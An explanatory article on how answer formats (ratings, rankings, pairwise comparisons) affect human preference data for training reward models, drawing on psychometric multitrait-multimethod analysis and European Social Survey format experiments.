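# Separating raters' values from the answer format in preference learning

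## What an answer contains besides the preference

Preference learning trains AI systems on human judgments of their outputs. Developers show people a chatbot's answers to a prompt and ask how good each one is or which is better. They use these judgments to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers, and its scores then guide the chatbot's training. People may rate each answer from 1 to 7, rank several answers, or choose between two, and what they seem to prefer can depend on the format. Psychologists have studied the same problem in tests and questionnaires since 1959, and they have ways to estimate how much of a person's response comes from the format.

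Suppose a rater reads two chatbot answers to a question about back pain, one at a time, and gives each a 5 out of 7. An hour later she sees them side by side and picks the first. Her choice indicates a preference that her ratings don't. She may have thought the first answer was worth 5.4 and the second 4.6, and rounded both to 5 because the scale allows only whole numbers. She may have no firm view and pick the second tomorrow. Or the direct comparison may have drawn her attention to something she had given little weight before, such as the list of symptoms that call for a doctor. In that case, the format changed the criteria she used, and a developer who wants to train on her values has to decide which judgment better reflects them.

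Two answers with equal ratings often still have a winner when compared directly. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings and direct comparisons of the same chatbot answers from human annotators. Of 500 pairs, 40.8 percent had equal ratings. The direct comparison still produced a winner in about two-thirds of those, or 27.5 percent of all pairs. The researchers gathered the two kinds of judgment independently, so the figures do not show individual raters changing their minds.

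### Three formats and two training losses

A rating is a score for one answer on its own. A ranking puts several answers in order. A pairwise comparison is a choice of the better of two, sometimes with a tie allowed. In practice, these formats overlap. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on training chatbots from human feedback describes a five-point comparison scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle. It also describes an eight-point scale from the early days of Anthropic's Claude that had no midpoint, so raters had to favor one answer.

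To train a reward model on ratings, Bansal and colleagues rescale each rating to a number a between 0 and 1 and minimise the squared error

(σ(f(x, y)) − a)²

averaged over all rated answers. Here x is the prompt, y the answer and f the reward model's score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With a straight-line rescaling a rating of 5 out of 7 becomes 0.67. The rater's two 5s therefore pull the model towards giving both answers the same score.

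Comparisons need another loss, because a choice between A and B contains no score for either. The usual solution is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which each answer has a score r and the probability that a judge prefers A to B depends on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Dividing the top and bottom of the first form by e^r(A) gives the second. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent and a lead of two gives 88. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the data. Lambert notes in *Lecture 2* that adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any prediction, and calls the model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature." It is still the default for comparison data, according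 to *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026).

Rankings usually go into the same loss. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI had labelers rank four to nine answers to each prompt, then split each ranking into all its pairs (6 from four answers, 36 from nine). Pairs from one ranking are strongly correlated, and the reward model overfitted when OpenAI shuffled pairs from different prompts together, so OpenAI kept all the pairs from each prompt in one batch. The alternative is the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices (the best of all, then the best of the rest, and so on) and reduces to Bradley-Terry when there are only two answers.

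The losses treat ties differently. Squared error handles two equal ratings like any other data. A tie in a comparison has no winner to put into the Bradley-Terry formula, and Bansal and colleagues dropped such pairs before training. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, reports that the standard model often gives tied items sizeably different scores, and replaces it with a version that treats a tie as a third outcome with its own probability. Strength of preference is also awkward to handle. According to Lambert, Meta's Llama 2 team added a margin to the loss so that strongly preferred answers would lead by more, and the Llama 3 team removed it after seeing diminishing gains at scale.

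None of this would matter much if ratings and comparisons both reflected the same underlying scores. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that a small squared error on the scores also limits the error in the pairwise probabilities, since scores close to the true ones have differences close to the true ones. But the proof assumes a single set of true scores, and it is unclear whether ratings and comparisons share one. Most developers don't have to face this question because they train on pairwise choices and, as Lambert puts it, keep ratings "on the side."

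### Trait, format and error

Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, starts from a simple sum:

answer = trait + format + random error

The trait is what the researcher wants to measure, here a value, a preference or the judged quality of a response. The format part is a systematic shift caused by how the person had to answer. Psychometricians call the format the method, and the variation it produces method variance. Random error is the remainder, which differs each time.

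An example with invented numbers shows how to estimate the parts of a measure that nobody observes separately. Suppose we measure two traits, how much people value thoroughness in an answer and how much they value politeness, in two formats each. In every measure, 50 percent of the variance between people comes from the trait, 20 percent from the format and 30 percent from random error. Suppose also that the traits and format effects are all unrelated to one another. The correlation between two measures then equals the share of variance that comes from the parts they have in common.

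| The two measures | Variance in common | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, same format, asked twice | .50 + .20 | .70 |
| Same trait, different formats | .50 | .50 |
| Unrelated traits, same format | .20 | .20 |
| Unrelated traits, different formats | none | 0 |

The .70 is the measure's reliability, the agreement between repeated measurements of one trait in one format. It includes the effect of the format, so a measure can be highly repeatable and still owe much of that to the format. Thoroughness and politeness are unrelated in this example, and the .20 correlation arises only because each person uses the format in a similar way from one question to the next. A table of such correlations for several traits and formats is called a multitrait-multimethod matrix, which Campbell and Fiske introduced in 1959. The values depend on the example's assumptions. If the two format effects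 correlated at .5, the second row would rise to .60 and overstate how well the formats agree about the trait.

The invented shares are fairly close to what researchers find. *Common Method Bias* (Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues, 2023) divides measures in the same way and averages seven meta-analyses of such matrices, which gives 41 percent for the trait, 24 percent for the method and 33 percent for random error. One of the seven, *Estimating Trait, Method, and Error Variance* (Cote and Buckley, 1987), covered 70 published data sets and put the trait's average share below half. These studies use "method" more broadly than format, so the 24 percent is not an estimate of the effect of switching from ratings to comparisons. In one meta-analysis, for example, the methods were three informants at each factory: the plant manager, the superintendent and the research coordinator.

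### How far people disagree with themselves

A correlation of .50 between two formats is, on its own, very little evidence that the format matters, because random error also lowers correlations. Suppose that in one population the same trait correlates .70 within one format and .50 between two formats. In a second population, format has no effect and answers are half trait and half random error, so both correlations are .50. The standard correction divides the correlation between formats by the reliability, here the correlation within one format (strictly, by the square root of the product of the two formats' reliabilities). It gives .71 in the first population and 1 in the second.

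Choices work the same way. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated pairwise comparisons of chatbot answers after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68 percent. They repeated their choice in 73.9 percent of cases where they had first called one answer much better, and in 58.6 percent where they had called it slightly better. The researchers considered the slight preferences too unstable and kept only the strong ones for their reward model.

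Leaving ties aside, a repeat rate of 68 percent would result if each choice independently matched a person's settled preference 80 percent of the time (.8 × .8 + .2 × .2 = .68). With that much noise, two formats would disagree on about 32 percent of pairs even if format had no effect. The 68 percent could easily be off by ten points in either direction because it comes from only 75 comparisons, and by more because only ten people made them. Even so, with noise of roughly this size, a disagreement between formats does not necessarily reflect a change of values.

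Raters' consistency with themselves also varies by task, so a figure from one task can't be used for another. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), annotators labelled attempts at social influence before and after a long stretch of annotation. They agreed with their own earlier labels at an average alpha of .442, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Experts reached .514 and non-experts .394. Part of the change in their labels may be learning rather than random error. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts a second time, and they correlated more with each other on the second round (.678) than either did with their own first scores, though the texts included some on which they had at first disagreed widely. Consistency was higher in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where people judged how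 similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale. They gave exactly the same score in 16 to 19 of 24 repeats, depending on the kind of similarity, even with the order reversed.

Agreement between different people is no substitute either. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, more often than the ten participants above agreed with themselves. Some answers may have no settled preference behind them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise this doubt in *Position*, citing an annotator who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

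### Format effects that cancel and format effects that do not

Once repeats have shown that a format effect is real, it still may or may not change which answer wins.

A response style is a person's habit of answering in a certain way whatever the question. A lenient rater who adds a point to everything gives two answers 6 and 5 where a stricter one gives 5 and 4. The gap is one point in both cases, so subtracting one of a rater's scores from the other removes the effect of leniency. A rater who spreads her scores widely makes the gap bigger but doesn't change the order. Subtraction only removes leniency if the same person scored both answers. If the lenient rater scores one and the strict rater the other, the difference in leniency can determine which answer scores higher. Subtraction also fails at the top of the scale, where answers worth 6 and 7 both get a 7 from the lenient rater, and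 Bansal and colleagues found that human annotators gave a perfect 7 to a large proportion of responses. A squared-error model trained on raw ratings from many people predicts one number per answer, so it has to treat differences in leniency as noise.

A format-by-attribute interaction is a change in the weight people give to an attribute, such as length or accuracy, when the format changes. For a simple case with two attributes, one can write

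score = style + w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × detail + error

where the weights w₁ and w₂ depend on the format. Let answer A have accuracy 5 and detail 8, and answer B accuracy 7 and detail 4. If people who rate answers one at a time weight the attributes equally, A gets 6.5 and B gets 5.5. If the same people put .8 on accuracy and .2 on detail when they compare answers directly, A gets 5.6 and B 6.4, and B wins. Subtraction removes the style term and leaves the weights where they were. Hiring a thousand more raters would shrink the random error and make the two formats disagree more firmly. The squared-error loss and the Bradley-Terry loss would then learn different orderings from unlimited data, each of them correctly.

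Bansal and colleagues describe a case in which annotators who compared two answers directly favoured the denser one and found the other dull, while annotators who rated the answers penalised the dense one heavily for its density and for seeming to ignore the instructions. The paper's abstract mentions the opposite case, in which annotators favoured density when rating and accuracy when comparing. Single pairs of answers cannot show which direction is typical, or whether the annotators already differed in taste.

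The same distinction appears in work on AI judges. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses a Rasch model, which predicts the odds of each answer from the rater's severity and the item's properties, and adds a term for each combination of rater and item. On the item that asks outright whether a comment is hate speech, all the language models in that analysis were less severe than their overall severity would predict. Correcting each model for its average severity would not remove this discrepancy. The interaction here is between raters and items, rather than between formats and attributes as above, but the algebra is similar.

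### Differences between people and differences between answers

The correlations in the table above are computed across people. That suits psychometrics, which usually compares people on traits such as how anxious they are or how much they value obedience. A reward model instead has to distinguish between responses to the same prompt.

In generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics that splits the variance of scores by source, the researcher makes the choice explicit by naming the objects to be told apart. Only effects that shift some objects more than others count as relative error. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), the objects are people, so an effect that raises everyone's score equally does not count as relative error. In *ChatGPT for automated grading of short answer questions in mechanical ventilation* (2025), the objects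 are students' answers, which a language model graded in five sessions. Differences between answers accounted for 71 percent of the variance, and differences in overall severity between sessions accounted for almost none.

The effect of leniency, the habit of scoring high, depends on what is being measured. In a study that measures people, leniency varies from person to person, so it gets mixed with the trait. When responses are being measured and each rater scores all of them, a rater's leniency raises every score equally and doesn't affect comparisons between responses. Even if method variance is large in a study of people, it may therefore come mostly from habits that do a reward model little harm.

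The reverse error is more dangerous for training. Suppose every rater gives long answers an extra point when rating but not when comparing. Adding the same number to everybody's score leaves correlations across people unchanged, so a multitrait-multimethod matrix computed across people would not reveal the bonus. A reward model trained on the ratings would still learn to favour length. To detect the bonus, researchers need the same responses judged in both formats, with repeats inside each format, and an analysis that compares responses rather than raters.

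## Campbell and Fiske's 1959 matrix of traits and methods

In 1920 the psychologist E. L. Thorndike noted that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated .63 with ratings of their voice quality. He thought this was unreasonably high and blamed a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a person colours every separate rating. He was probably right, but he was relying on common sense, and intelligent teachers may really have better voices. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, use this case to explain that a researcher needs several traits and several methods in the same study to demonstrate that a method has affected the scores. Their "methods" include interviews, ratings by classmates and equipment for testing rats, but the same logic applies when the methods are answer formats, such as a 1 to 7 rating and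 a choice between two options.

### Why both have to vary

When one questionnaire measures several traits, two of its scores can correlate because the traits are related or because each person fills in questionnaires in a characteristic way. If the correlation is .51, the researcher cannot tell from these scores how much comes from each source. Suppose the researcher also measures the second trait by interview, and this score correlates .22 with the questionnaire score for the first trait. If the two methods have nothing in common and are about equally reliable, the relation between the traits accounts for .22 of the original correlation and the shared questionnaire method for the other .29.

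When a researcher measures only one trait by two methods, a correlation of .57 may reflect the trait or an overlap between the methods, for instance because the same person fills in both forms. To tell which, the researcher has to check how highly the two methods correlate when they measure different traits. If that correlation is also about .57, the agreement is no evidence for the trait. A low correlation between the two measures of the same trait is just as hard to interpret, since either method may be poor.

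Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. When the same person rates two chatbot answers and also compares them as a pair, the two methods are rather similar, so agreement between them is weaker evidence of validity than agreement between a questionnaire and observed behaviour would be.

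### A matrix with invented numbers

Campbell and Fiske illustrated this with a made-up matrix for three traits (A, B and C) and three methods (1, 2 and 3). In *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Trochim uses sixth-grade pupils' self-esteem, self-disclosure and locus of control as the traits, and a written test, a teacher's rating and a parent's rating as the methods. A1 is then self-esteem on the written test. Reliabilities are in parentheses, and correlations between different methods of measuring the same trait are in bold.

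| | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (.89) | | | | | | | | |
| B1 | .51 | (.89) | | | | | | | |
| C1 | .38 | .37 | (.76) | | | | | | |
| A2 | **.57** | .22 | .09 | (.93) | | | | | |
| B2 | .22 | **.57** | .10 | .68 | (.94) | | | | |
| C2 | .11 | .11 | **.46** | .59 | .58 | (.84) | | | |
| A3 | **.56** | .22 | .11 | **.67** | .42 | .33 | (.94) | | |
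| B3 | .23 | **.58** | .12 | .43 | **.66** | .34 | .67 | (.92) | |
| C3 | .11 | .11 | **.45** | .34 | .32 | **.58** | .58 | .60 | (.85) |

The top three rows cover only method 1. The next three rows begin with a block that compares method 2 with method 1, and the values on its bold diagonal are .57, .57, and .46. The other six values in the block, from .09 to .22, come from pairs of measures that share neither trait nor method.

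Campbell and Fiske judge such a matrix by four criteria:

1. Different methods of measuring the same trait should agree substantially. This is convergent validity. All nine values, from .45 to .67, meet the criterion.
2. Each of these values should be higher than the others in its row and column of the same block. The .57 for trait A across methods 1 and 2 has to beat .22, .09, .22 and .11. Every trait passes. The requirement may seem too obvious to state, but published data often fail it.
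3. A measure should correlate more highly with another method's measure of the same trait than with its own method's measures of other traits. A1 passes, with .57 and .56 against .51 and .38. A2 fails, because it correlates .68 with B2 but only .57 with A1 and .67 with A3. All the measures in methods 2 and 3 fail in some comparison, which the two psychologists thought typical of real research.
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern throughout. Here A and B always correlate more highly with each other than either does with C, whether the level is .51 or .22.

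The last three criteria concern discriminant validity, which is evidence that measures of different traits do not correlate too highly. The matrix also gives a rough estimate of the method effect. Traits A and B correlate .51 within method 1 and .68 within method 2, but .22 across the two methods, so the differences are .29 for method 1 and .46 for method 2.

The same-trait correlations are higher between methods 2 and 3 (.67, .66 and .58) than between either of them and method 1, but so are the different-trait correlations (.32 to .43). The same-trait values exceed the different-trait values by .27 on average, compared with .39 for methods 1 and 2. An overlap between two methods raises every correlation between them, including the ones that look like evidence of validity. Campbell and Fiske therefore settle for relative validity, meaning agreement about a trait beyond whatever the methods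 share.

### What the published matrices looked like

Matrices of this kind were rare in 1959, and the ones Campbell and Fiske found were mostly discouraging. They had not searched the literature exhaustively, but they say they did not pick out bad examples.

One of the oldest matrices was Kelley and Krey's, from 1934, in which schoolchildren rated one another's character and also took a word-association test. Peer ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated .74, almost as high as the reliabilities of the two ratings (.82 and .80). The best agreement between the peer ratings and the test on the same trait was .16, for school drive. Honesty on the test correlated .12 with peer-rated honesty and .16 with peer-rated poise. Part of the trouble was the test's low reliability, between .28 and .42 depending on the trait. The correction for unreliability described earlier raises the agreement on school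 drive to only about .28, so random error explains only some of the low agreement. The same correction raises the correlation between peer-rated courtesy and honesty to .91, which means the children hardly distinguished the two.

Method effects also turned up in animals. In 1937, Anderson measured hunger, thirst and sex drive in rats, using an obstruction box and an activity wheel. Hunger and thirst correlated .87 on the wheel, about as highly as each correlated with itself on retesting (.83 and .92). Hunger showed some validity, because its correlation across the two devices (.48) was higher than the correlation between hunger on either device and a different drive on the other. Thirst correlated .33 across the devices, which was too low to meet the same standard.

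Burwen and Campbell's 1957 study of attitudes to authority shows how a single method can produce a false finding. In interviews, attitudes to one's father and one's boss correlated .64, as they might if people had a general attitude to authority. Comparisons with a checklist of descriptive traits did not support this theory. Attitude to father in the interview correlated .19 with attitude to boss on the checklist, and the reverse pairing gave .08. The two measures of attitude to boss correlated −.10. Even the interviews were poor evidence for the theory, since attitudes to father and to peers correlated .65 there, and peers are not authorities. The checklist was unreliable and only 57 people took part in the interviews, so the study could have missed a weak general attitude, but it does show that the .64 alone is not good evidence for one.

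The example closest to answer formats comes from H. S. Conrad's data on knowledge of mechanical and electrical facts, tested with verbal and pictorial items. The two kinds of knowledge correlated .63 in verbal form and .64 in pictorial form. Verbal and pictorial scores correlated .61 for mechanical knowledge and .51 for electrical, not far above the .49 and .45 for different knowledge in different forms. Philip Vernon attributed 61 percent of the systematic variance to a general factor, and just over 21 and 11 percent to the form and content of the items, respectively. Campbell and Fiske regard the figure for form as a minimum, because both forms used multiple-choice items and the same kind of answer sheet, and any effect of those would be included in the general factor along with real ability.

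The best results came from a study in which staff, teammates and the students themselves rated 124 clinical psychology students on 22 traits. No trait fully met the second criterion in all three pairings of raters. Thirteen did fairly well, with at most 10 of the 42 comparison values in each pairing exceeding the raters' agreement on the trait. Yet students' ratings of their own assertiveness correlated .48 with teammates' ratings of the students' talkativeness, which was higher than the agreement between students and teammates on either assertiveness (.46) or talkativeness (.43).

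### When traits and methods change places

Campbell and Fiske concede that the line between trait and method depends on the purpose of the test: "an unwanted response set for one tester may be a trait for another." A response set is what the previous section called a response style. For example, a readiness to agree with any statement is a nuisance to a researcher who wants opinions, but someone studying conformity may want to measure it.

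Campbell and Fiske illustrate the point with data that Robert L. Thorndike, E. L. Thorndike's son, published in 1936. He had correlated the subtests of a social intelligence test with those of a mental alertness test. Six of the subtests form three pairs, each with one social and one abstract task, covering memory, comprehension and vocabulary. The same 15 correlations among these six can be analyzed with social intelligence and mental alertness as the traits and the kinds of task as the methods, or with memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the traits and the social or abstract content as the method.

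| Pair of subtests | Correlations | If the trait is the kind of intelligence | If the trait is the kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, different content | .31, .48, .47 | Different traits, same method | Same trait, different methods |
| Both social, different tasks | .30, .23, .31 | Same trait, different methods | Different traits, same method |
| Both abstract, different tasks | .38, .58, .48 | Same trait, different methods | Different traits, same method |
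| Different task and content | .29 to .40 | Neither in common | Neither in common |

On the first reading, social intelligence fails because its three subtests correlate with one another no more highly than pairs that share neither trait nor method. Mental alertness does better. On the second reading, comprehension (.48) and vocabulary (.47) show some validity, but memory (.31) does not. The values in the bottom row are the baseline in both readings, so Campbell and Fiske consider comparisons with them the most generally useful.

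Campbell and Fiske list three possibilities when two methods, such as two answer formats, disagree: neither method measures the trait adequately, one of them measures something else, or the trait is not a single thing and people's responses depend on the method. The third possibility includes the rater whose criteria change with the format, and no statistical test can determine which of her judgments a developer ought to want. Fiske (1997), in *The Method in Multitrait-Multimethod (MT-MM)*, suggested labelling every set of measurements with both its concept and its method. He contrasted psychology with the measurement of temperature, where about twenty methods agree closely and physicists have a theory of why each one works. He also doubted that the matrices published since 1959 were any better than those in the original collection.

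### What raw correlations leave out

The four criteria use uncorrected correlations, which unreliability can distort. In the invented matrix, halving B2's reliability from .94 to .47 would lower its correlation with A1 from .22 to about .16. The apparent method effect in method 1 would then grow from .29 to .35, although nothing about method 1 had changed. Campbell and Fiske warn about this, and about samples in which people differ too little on a trait, which also lowers correlations. In the study of psychology students, most people rated themselves favourably, and the narrow range of scores weakened the agreement between self-ratings and other ratings.

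The criteria also provide no number for how well a matrix meets them. Campbell and Fiske deliberately offered no summary statistic because they wanted researchers to use the matrix to improve their tests. Schmitt and Stults, in *Methodology Review*, report that this drew complaints early on, and that critics also found hidden assumptions: that traits and methods are uncorrelated, that methods are uncorrelated with one another, and that a method affects all traits equally. The last assumption is doubtful for preference data, given the format-by-attribute interactions described earlier. Later researchers turned to factor models that estimate variance shares, but Brannick and Spector, in *Estimation Problems in the Block-Diagonal Model of the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, had estimation problems with the most popular kind in 17 of 18 published matrices.

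### The 2026 revision

Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, keep the criteria but change the correlations they apply them to. They measure each combination of trait and method with several questions where possible, use a factor model to separate what those questions have in common from their random errors, and correlate the common parts. They turn each criterion into a difference between average correlations, with a standard error, so that researchers can test it. They also treat traits and methods alike and run every comparison in both directions.

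Their data come from 18,047 eighth-grade students in TIMSS 2007, an international study of mathematics and science in schools. The article and its supplement, *Multi-Domain-Multi-Construct (MDMC) Paradigm*, each list four countries, but only Slovenia is on both lists. The counts in the supplement add up to 18,047. The five traits are self-concept (how good students think they are at a subject), intrinsic motivation, extrinsic motivation, aspirations and achievement. School subjects, from mathematics to biology, take the place of methods.

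| What the two measures share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The trait, in different subjects | .43 |
| The subject, for different traits | .39 |
| Neither | .15 |

Measures of the same trait therefore pass the second criterion by .28 but the third by only .04, although with so many students even .04 is clearly different from zero. If the school subjects are treated as the traits instead, the .39 becomes the evidence of convergence and the last difference becomes −.04. Passing the third criterion in one direction always means failing it in the other, and this also holds for single correlations. Self-concept in mathematics correlates .51 with self-concept in physics and .35 with extrinsic motivation in mathematics, so the difference is .16 if self-concept is the trait and −.16 if mathematics is.

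Marsh and colleagues also divide the variance, assigning .15 to general differences between students, .28 to traits and .24 to subjects. The remaining .33 comes from particular combinations of trait and subject, such as enjoying biology more than one would expect from a student's enjoyment of other subjects and general attitude to biology. Some of it may still be random error, because aspirations were measured with a single question, so the correction could not be applied there. Even so, a model that only adds a trait effect to a method effect cannot represent such combinations.

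The study tests the revised procedure and provides little evidence about answer formats. Questionnaires in which students responded to statements on a rating scale measured four of the five traits, and a test measured the fifth, achievement. Within a subject, the questionnaire traits correlated on average between .38 and .77 with one another and between .02 and .33 with achievement. The shared format may have raised the correlations among the questionnaire traits, or the motivational traits may be more closely related to one another than to achievement. Separating these explanations would require a second way of measuring motivation.

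## Survey experiments that estimate the share of an answer due to its format

The European Social Survey interviews random samples of people in more than thirty countries about politics and society. Towards the end of the interview, people answer a few of the questions a second time, usually in a different format. Both answers measure the same trait in the same person, so a difference between them comes from the format, random error or something that happened in between. Researchers use these repeats to estimate how much of the variation in people's answers comes from each source.

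Several of the experiments compare two common formats, agree-disagree scales and item-specific scales. On an agree-disagree scale, respondents rate how strongly they agree with a statement, for example that doctors usually discuss a treatment with the patient before deciding on it. On an item-specific scale, they rate how often doctors do this, from "never or almost never" to "always or almost always". Questionnaire designers like agree-disagree scales because the same answer options fit any statement.

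### Three formats, two per person

A full multitrait-multimethod design with three traits and three formats asks every respondent nine questions. In 2004, Saris, Satorra and Coenders proposed a shorter version called the split-ballot design. Everyone answers three questions in one format during the main interview. About an hour later, one random group answers them again in a second format, and another answers them in a third. Nobody answers more than six questions, and random assignment keeps the groups comparable.

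The name comes from an older kind of experiment, in which different groups get different versions of a question. For example, one group is asked if they agree that doctors usually discuss treatments, and another if they agree that doctors rarely do. If a larger share of the first group agrees than of the second group disagrees, some people are probably agreeing with whatever they hear, a habit psychologists call acquiescence. The older experiment can detect acquiescence in a population, but it can't estimate how much of the variation between people acquiescence explains, because each person answers only one version.

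### Reliability, validity and quality

Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, report four split-ballot experiments. They analyse them with the true-score model, which has two equations for the answer Y to question i in format j:

Yᵢⱼ = rᵢⱼTᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Tᵢⱼ = vᵢⱼFᵢ + mᵢⱼMⱼ

T is the true score, the stable part of the answer. It consists of the trait F and the person's reaction to the format, M, and e is random error. All the variables except e have a variance of 1, so the squared coefficients are shares of variance:

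- r² is the reliability, the share of the answer's variance that is stable.
- v² is the validity, the share of the stable part that comes from the trait. The format accounts for the rest of the stable part, m² = 1 − v².
- q² = r²v² is the quality, the share of the whole answer that comes from the trait.

The format's share of the whole answer is therefore reliability minus quality. The invented measure in the first section, with 50 percent trait, 20 percent format and 30 percent error, has a reliability of .70, a validity of .71 and a quality of .50.

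Felderer, Repke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predicting the Validity and Reliability of Survey Questions* that "validity" in the narrow sense used here doesn't cover whether a question captures the intended concept or predicts anything outside the survey. A question can therefore have a validity of 1 even if it measures the wrong concept.

The basic model also keeps the assumption, questioned earlier, that a format affects all traits equally. If agree-disagree wording changes how people understand just one of the three questions, the model has no term for that change, so most of it ends up in the random error.

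### Fourteen countries on what doctors do

In one of the four experiments, everyone answered three item-specific questions in the main interview about how often doctors keep the whole truth from patients, treat them as equals and discuss treatments before deciding. Later, one random group rated how much they agreed with statements that doctors "usually" do these things, and another rated statements that doctors "rarely" do them. The coefficients are averages over 14 countries, and the last column is the reliability minus the quality.

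| Question | Format | Reliability | Validity | Quality | Format's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the whole truth from patients | Item-specific | .21 | 1 | .21 | 0 |
| | Agree-disagree, "usually" | .51 | .94 | .48 | .03 |
| | Agree-disagree, "rarely" | .20 | .91 | .20 | 0 |
| Treat patients as equals | Item-specific | .76 | 1 | .76 | 0 |
| | Agree-disagree, "usually" | .59 | .68 | .40 | .19 |
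| | Agree-disagree, "rarely" | .45 | .37 | .18 | .27 |
| Discuss the treatment first | Item-specific | .74 | 1 | .74 | 0 |
| | Agree-disagree, "usually" | .59 | .62 | .37 | .22 |
| | Agree-disagree, "rarely" | .46 | .41 | .20 | .26 |

For the questions about equality and treatment, the item-specific scale had higher quality in every country. For the "rarely" statements, the format accounted for more of the variation in answers than the trait did. The question about the whole truth worked badly in most formats, and Saris and colleagues suspect that people don't know what their doctors hold back.

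They attribute the weakness of agree-disagree scales to people having to translate their views into the scale's terms. Someone who disagrees with "I am generally a happy person" may be unhappy, neither happy nor unhappy, happy 55 percent of the time, or always happy and so dissatisfied with the word "generally". "Strongly" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to an extreme position or a firm conviction. If a person resolves these ambiguities differently from one question to the next, reliability falls. If each person resolves them consistently but differently from other people, their answers contain a format effect. Acquiescence would look the same in the model, and the experiments don't separate the two explanations.

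In an experiment about which immigrants a country should admit, the question about people of a different race or ethnic group had a reliability of .96 on a seven-point agree-disagree scale but a quality of only .47. Nearly half of the variation in these very stable answers came from the format. Format effects were small when people described their jobs on a scale from "not at all true" to "very true". Validity was .98 or higher, and the scale had lower quality than item-specific scales only because its answers were less reliable.

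### How firm the estimates are

The item-specific scale for doctors had a validity of exactly 1 in all 14 countries, which is hard to believe as a measurement. The analysis may have set the format's effect to zero, or the estimates may have stopped at that limit. In the immigration experiment, one random group answered the identical item-specific scale a second time. The scale's validity was exactly 1 in all 23 countries in the main interview, but between .82 and .88 on the repeat. Since the format was the same, some of the model's estimated format effect must depend on the place in the interview, on tiredness or on the model itself.

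The item-specific scale's advantage is smaller but still large in a fairer comparison that uses only the repeats. Its quality was .76 or .77, compared with .48 to .51 for a five-point agree-disagree scale and .44 to .47 for a seven-point one.

In a later analysis of 28 of the survey's experiments, *Measurement quality of 67 common social sciences questions across countries and languages* (Poses, Revilla and colleagues, 2021) reported rather different numbers. Its procedure first fits the model to all countries together, then uses the result to stabilise the estimates for each country. For the formats in the main interview, the average qualities of the three questions in each of the four experiments compare as follows.

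| Questions and format | Saris and colleagues | Poses and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, item-specific | .21, .76, .74 | .25, .52, .47 |
| One's job, "not at all true" to "very true" | .64, .58, .60 | .76, .66, .63 |
| Which immigrants to admit, item-specific | .85, .89, .88 | .76, .80, .81 |
| Effects of immigration, item-specific | .76, .81, .76 | .58, .60, .57 |

Eight of the nine item-specific estimates fell, and all three for the "true" scale rose. The two analyses cover different sets of countries, which may explain part of the change. Poses and colleagues report averages only for the main interview, so the table doesn't show what happened to the agree-disagree repeats. Item-specific scales are probably better, but the size of their advantage in the 2010 article is less certain than the agreement among countries suggests.

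Quality can also vary within a single format. The questions on the effects of immigration scored .57 to .60 in the survey's third round and .73 to .78 in the sixth, on the same 11-point scale. Poses and colleagues suggest that this may be due to differences in the countries or in the other formats used in the experiment.

### Remembering the first answer

The model assumes that the random errors in the two answers are independent, which is false if a person remembers her first answer and repeats it. Her answers then agree more than they otherwise would, and the model attributes the extra agreement to the trait because it assumes the two formats share nothing else. Memory can also hide the weakness of a difficult format. Someone who chose 6 on a seven-point scale can convert it to about 80 on a 101-point scale without working out what the 101 points mean.

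Van Meurs and Saris concluded in 1990 that 20 minutes of other questions were enough to keep people from remembering their earlier answers. The survey usually leaves about an hour between repeated questions, and Saris and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which people could not recall attitudes they had reported an hour before. But according to Poses and colleagues, more recent experiments found memory effects after 20 minutes, and some methodologists doubt that even much longer gaps rule them out. In the doctors experiment, the item-specific questions came first, so memory could only have helped people with the agree-disagree statements. That would have worked against the main finding, though the absolute figures may still be too high.

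A longer gap, such as the three days in the study of repeated chatbot comparisons described earlier, makes it harder for participants to remember their choices but leaves more time for a real change of mind.

### Predicting the quality of new questions

Such experiments are too expensive for most surveys, but researchers can instead use the Survey Quality Predictor, a free online tool. It predicts a draft question's reliability and validity from features the researcher enters, such as the topic, the number of answer categories and the number of words. Version 3.0 was trained on 6,218 questions from more than 600 experiments in up to 28 languages. It uses random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

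On questions left out of training, Felderer and colleagues found mean squared errors of about .0046 for both coefficients (r and v, before squaring), so a typical error is about .07. These questions come from only 56 basic designs, repeated across countries. If versions of the same question appeared in both the training and test data, the error for a completely new question could be larger. The tool also tends to overestimate the quality of the worst questions, which designers most need to find.

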